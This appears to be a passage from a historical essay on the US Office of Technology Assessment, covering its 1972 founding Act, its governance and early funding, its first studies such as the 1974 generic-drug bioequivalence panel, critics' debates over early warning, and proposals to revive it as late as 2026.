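Only a committee chairman, the Board, or the director in consultation with the Board could request an assessment. A chairman could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. Those members had to go through the chairman, and the Act does not say that he must pass on their request. Individual members of Congress and the public had no right to request a study.

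Completed assessments had to go to the committee that asked for them or to other appropriate committees. The House had wanted more openness, and its version said that the office's reports "shall be made freely available to the public", except where security laws or the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act applied. The final Act kept those exceptions but changed "shall" to "may", so the office had no clear duty to publish a report even when no exception applied.

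### The Board, the director and the Council

The Board sets policy and the director carries it out. The Board appoints the director for six years but can remove him sooner. Its chairmanship alternates between the House and the Senate with each new Congress, and the vice chairman comes from the other chamber.

The Board needs a majority of seven votes to issue a subpoena, so the six members from one party cannot issue one without at least one vote from the other side. The Act also lets the Board report a recommendation only if a majority agrees, although Esch had told the House that the office was not intended to recommend a course of action. Hahn and Chalk expected the office to send its reports to committees "with or without recommendation, as appropriate".

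The Board appoints ten members of the public to the Advisory Council for four-year terms. The Comptroller General and the director of CRS hold the other two seats. The qualifications for public members are the same as in the earlier bills, except that the Act adds the social sciences by name. The Council can review proposed studies and finished assessments and make recommendations on them, but only when the Board asks. Public members therefore have much less power than they would have had under the earlier bills, which gave them voting seats.

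### Working through other organisations

The Act barred the office from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, much as Harvey Brooks's panel had advised. The office could instead hire outside people and organisations to do the work. Hahn and Chalk expected its staff to define each assessment, choose a contractor, supervise the work and write a summary for the committee that had requested the assessment.

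The Act required executive agencies to give information and technical assistance directly to the office when it asked. This requirement addressed the complaint of 1963 more directly than most of the Act did. The figures might still come from the people running a programme, but the office's own experts could decide what to ask for and check the answers.

The Act also gives three existing agencies a part in the work:

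- CRS may provide the office with any service it already provides to Congress, and the Librarian of Congress may create new CRS divisions for the purpose.
- GAO handles the office's finances and administration, including accounting, personnel and purchasing. This reduced the duplication that had worried those who wanted to use an existing agency.
- The office has to keep in regular contact with the National Science Foundation about research on technology assessment, so that the two do not duplicate each other's work. The Act also lets the Foundation support studies of the effects of science on society, including studies that OTA requests. Those studies have to be unclassified, and OTA pays for them where feasible.

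The Act required the office to send Congress a report by 15 March each year. The report had to evaluate methods of assessment and, where feasible, identify technologies that needed future study. The office could use it to raise subjects that no committee had asked about, although starting a full assessment still required a request from a committee chairman, the Board or the director.

The Act authorised up to $5 million in total for the two fiscal years ending in June 1973 and June 1974, and whatever sums were necessary after that. The committee's bill had authorised the money for fiscal 1972, but that year was more than half over when the House debated it, so Davis had the dates changed. An authorisation only limits what Congress may later provide, so the office could not use the money to hire anyone until Congress passed a separate appropriation.

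## How did the office open, and did it match the original idea?

OTA began work in January 1974, 15 months after Nixon signed the Act. Kunkle attributes the delay to trouble finding office space, but the Office of Technology Assessment (1974), in its annual report that March, attributed it to funds that had only recently arrived.

The second explanation fits the dates better, since the office could not pay a director or staff before November 1973. Limited space may have slowed progress in the last two months. When assessment work began, all ten staff members shared three rooms in the old Congressional Hotel, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* (1978).

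### More than a year without money

The Board was partly responsible for the delay. Senator Kennedy became its chairman in January 1973, but the Board didn't hold its first organisational meeting until 10 April. A week later the House passed its legislative branch spending bill for fiscal 1974, which started that July. The Board had no budget ready, so the bill included nothing for OTA. John Davis, by then a Board member, told the House that the Board would ask the Senate for money instead.

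In May the Board requested $289,000 for the rest of fiscal 1973. The Senate Appropriations Committee agreed, but House and Senate negotiators removed the money. The Board also requested $3.98 million for fiscal 1974, which the Senate approved in July. Negotiators cut this to $2 million in October, and Nixon signed the bill on 1 November.

The cut was less severe than it looks. The $2 million had to last only eight months, the equivalent of $3 million a year, and OTA used only about $1.3 million of it by the end of June 1974. Losing a year probably hurt the office more than the cut did.

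The executive agencies still had their own experts after Nixon abolished his Science Advisory Committee, and Kennedy cited that advantage to argue for OTA's funding. He told the Appropriations Committee that the executive branch's scientific capability had "grown immensely" over two decades, while Congress's ability to evaluate its programmes had "stumbled along at a snail's pace". He added that recent events had shown both chambers the need to strengthen Congress, which Kunkle reads as a reference to Watergate. Kunkle found the speech in Board minutes of 6 March 1974, so Kennedy was probably defending the next year's request. OTA asked for $5 million and got $4 million.

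### The first staff and the first requests

The Board unanimously appointed Daddario director on the day the office's funding came through. Mosher was the Board's vice chairman, and Davis and Esch also had seats, so several of the people who had argued for the bill now ran the office. In December the Board approved Daniel De Simone, a former White House assistant on science policy, as deputy director. The National Science Foundation and CRS lent professional staff, and GAO kept the accounts. The office was meant to free Congress from the executive branch's experts, but it began with some of their help. By March 1974 it had 16 staff and planned to add 26 more by the end of June.

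Harold Brown, president of the California Institute of Technology, chaired the Advisory Council. Edward Wenk was vice chairman, and the other members included Jerome Wiesner, executives from Dow Chemical and Texas Instruments, an ecologist, and Hazel Henderson, who wrote about environmental and social issues. Elmer Staats and Lester Jayson held the two agency seats.

On 21 December 1973 Kennedy wrote to all the committee chairmen to ask what they wanted studied. The main requests that OTA had received by mid-March were:

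| Who asked | Subject |
|---|---|
| House Judiciary Committee | Offshore oil and gas, and a plan to triple the area leased for drilling |
| Senator Hollings, for a Commerce subcommittee | Offshore drilling, fisheries and deepwater ports |
| Senator Humphrey | Whether the government had good enough information to plan farm policy |
| House Committee on Science and Astronautics (Teague and Mosher) | Energy, a technical data bank for Congress, scarce imported materials, and technology that could create jobs |
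| Senate Commerce Committee | Eleven topics, including nuclear waste, railway track and predator poisons |
| Senator Hartke | Technology's effect on national growth |
| Senators Byrd and Case, for an Appropriations subcommittee | Automatic control of city trains, after failures in San Francisco's new system |
| House Merchant Marine and Science committees | Shipping technology |

One of the topics the Commerce Committee wanted assessed was whether anyone could measure environmental damage well enough to base a tax on it. The assessment was meant to help design a pollution fee, which Larry Ruff had wanted instead of technology assessment.

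In February 1974 the Board chose six areas: food, energy, the oceans, materials, urban mass transit, and whether chemically equivalent drugs work equally well. Each matched a Board member's request. Humphrey had asked about food, Hollings about the oceans, Case about trains, Teague and Mosher about energy and materials, and Kennedy about the drugs. Other committees shared some of these interests, but the office's first studies also served members who had chosen them.

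The first projects were:

- an assessment of the national food supply and the information systems used to plan for it
- an assessment of oil and gas on the Outer Continental Shelf, the federally controlled seabed off the coast
- a plan for continuing work on energy, including coal, solar, oil shale and nuclear power
- a plan for an information system on materials
- a review of the technical means of comparing drugs
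- an assessment of urban transit, with emphasis on automatic train control

OTA planned to contract out all of these assessments and build up its own ability to do them later. Its $5 million budget request included $3.5 million for contracts, advisory panels and consultants. Kellman quotes a critic who predicted that OTA would "simply be a contracting agency". This turned out to be too strong, as a year later the Office of Technology Assessment (1975) described a mixture of contractors, expert panels and its own staff, who were writing a study of oil tankers themselves.

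### The first study

Kennedy also chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, which had heard drug manufacturers and administration experts contradict each other about generic drugs. A generic has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug, but the senators could not tell whether it worked as well. They needed technical advice independent of the industry and the administration, the kind Miller and Bartlett had wanted in 1963.

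The Board considered the proposal on 6 February 1974. It had planned to get the Advisory Council's views before approving any study, but Daddario said the Council would not meet for another month. According to Kunkle, Hollings called the wait "ridiculous", and Daddario agreed to go ahead. The Council met on 12 March and the study panel first met on 12 April, so waiting would have delayed the study by five weeks at most.

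Robert Berliner, dean of medicine at Yale, led the panel of nine specialists. Frederick Robbins, a member of the Advisory Council, joined them ex officio, which gave the Council some part in a study it had not helped choose. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Drug Bioequivalence* (1974), the panel had to decide whether existing technology could show, without treatment trials in patients, that products with the same physical and chemical composition had comparable effects. It considered only ordinary tablets and capsules, leaving out coated and timed-release products.

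The panel concentrated on bioavailability, meaning how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream and how fast. Two tablets may contain the same amount of the same ingredient but dissolve differently. The panel's main example was digoxin, a heart drug. Doctors had noticed that some patients needed unusually large doses for no apparent reason, and tests found little of the drug in their blood. Researchers then gave the same people, in turn, each of four digoxin products available in one hospital. Peak blood concentrations differed up to sevenfold. This was dangerous because as little as twice the effective dose of digoxin could be fatal.

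The panel's 11 conclusions did not fully support either side of the dispute. Existing standards did not guarantee that chemically equivalent products were equally available to the body, and even batches from one manufacturer could differ. These differences had caused a few known treatment failures and probably others that nobody had recognised. But the panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to test every drug in people. Most of the testing methods already existed, and regulators could reserve such tests for drugs where a difference mattered most, such as those with a narrow margin between an effective and a toxic dose.

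The panel therefore called for an official list of interchangeable drugs. Some drugs could go on the list once they met improved manufacturing standards. Riskier ones would also need evidence that they reached the bloodstream equally well, either from direct tests or from standards already shown to ensure it. The panel also wanted a single body to set standards, fuller reporting by manufacturers, and an end to legal exemptions for older drugs.

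These were recommendations, some for changes in the law, despite Esch's assurance to the House. The Board forwarded them with a covering letter that did not endorse them, which let Congress hear what the experts thought it should do without OTA taking a position.

On 15 July, three months after the panel first met, the Board sent the report to the two committees responsible for health. Kennedy's subcommittee held a hearing on it on 22 July, according to the library record for the Senate Subcommittee on Health's *Brand names and generic drugs, 1974* (1974).

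### Early warning or answers on request?

Shortly before the drug report was finished, Kellman wrote that the project was "not T.A., but rather an exercise in measuring chemical effects". He objected that it answered one technical question without looking at how the country made medicines or whether other methods might improve medical care. He is right that the project was much narrower than the assessments Daddario had described in 1967. The panel did trace an effect from the tablet to the patient, as Daddario had asked, but its subject was already in dispute before a Senate subcommittee, so the study could hardly serve as an early warning.

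Kellman thought that only the agricultural project started from a clear policy goal and compared alternatives throughout. He also suspected OTA of avoiding controversy, since it had no work under way on weapons, pesticides or nuclear energy. OTA soon took up one of these subjects. On 1 February 1975, a panel led by Wiesner met to review the Defense Department's estimates of the civilian damage from a limited nuclear attack. The panel criticised the estimates in detail and advised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to demand more information from the department. The review directly checked the executive branch's figures, but a committee had again requested the work.

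Kunkle argues more broadly that OTA became a source of advice on demand and that outside experts had little say in what it studied. At the first joint meeting of the Board and the Council, on 24 January 1974, Council members began to suggest ideas, including ways to improve environmental policy. Mosher warned them that Congress "would immediately rebel" if OTA appeared to be making policy decisions. The Council was to be a sounding board for topics that came from congressional committees.

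Kunkle writes that this treatment led Brown to resign in 1975, but OTA's report for 1977 dates his resignation from the Council to 20 January 1977, the day Jimmy Carter became president. Brown became Carter's secretary of defense. OTA's reports also show that Brown was still chairman in March 1975 and that Wiesner had replaced him by the time the Office of Technology Assessment (1977) reported on its work in 1976. Brown may have given up the chair in 1975 out of frustration and his Council seat in 1977 to join Carter's cabinet.

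The Council also did more than Kunkle's account suggests. Its members held hearings in five cities and helped write the criteria for choosing studies. Two of these criteria could favour very different topics. One was whether a technology's effects were irreversible, which is a good reason to assess it early. The other was how likely Congress was to act on the assessment, which favours subjects already on Congress's agenda.

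By March 1975 OTA had received 47 letters from Congress proposing 105 topics, more than enough to occupy a small office. A Council subcommittee led by Wiesner recommended setting aside part of the budget for early warning. Also in March, Daddario wrote that OTA would develop a way to call attention to issues that had "not yet surfaced as matters of political concern".

Two years later he defended the office more firmly, describing early warning as "a built-in aspect of most of our studies". One study had found that a single floating nuclear power plant off New Jersey could lead to many more along the country's coasts, and that no responsible agency had analysed what that would mean. In this case a committee's request led to a warning about something larger, but such warnings would not cover technologies that no committee had thought to ask about. In July 1977, two months after Daddario announced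 his resignation, the Board approved a reserve of about a quarter of its project money for important longer-term studies that might not yet concern Congress.

The main reply to the critics is that Congress had voted for an office that answered to its committees. Mosher had promised the House that OTA would be "solely" a servant of Congress, and the Brooks amendment then tightened congressional control. In 1975 the Board's leaders said the "primary criterion of success" was timely and useful service to the standing committees. Kunkle accepts much of this and concludes that OTA developed largely as members of Congress had wanted.

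The reply is convincing about the House debate but less so about the final Act, which made "early indications" the office's basic function and restored a role for the director in starting studies. The Board could have funded more early warning from the start. Kellman was nevertheless reluctant to blame OTA, because Congress had given it few clear goals and too little money for broad assessments. He also doubted that Congress, which usually made laws in small steps, would have had much use for them.

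### The law after 1995

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but did not repeal the Act. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2020 that Congress could therefore reopen the office by appropriating money and reestablishing the Board and the Council. The House approved $6 million for OTA in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. GAO now does technology assessments for Congress. On 29 October 2026, five representatives from both parties introduced H.R. 10946, which would rebuild OTA as a Congressional Office of Technology. Their announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Beyer, 2026), lists AI among the subjects on which Congress needs independent advice. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill specifies no funding and that similar bills in earlier Congresses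 did not advance.
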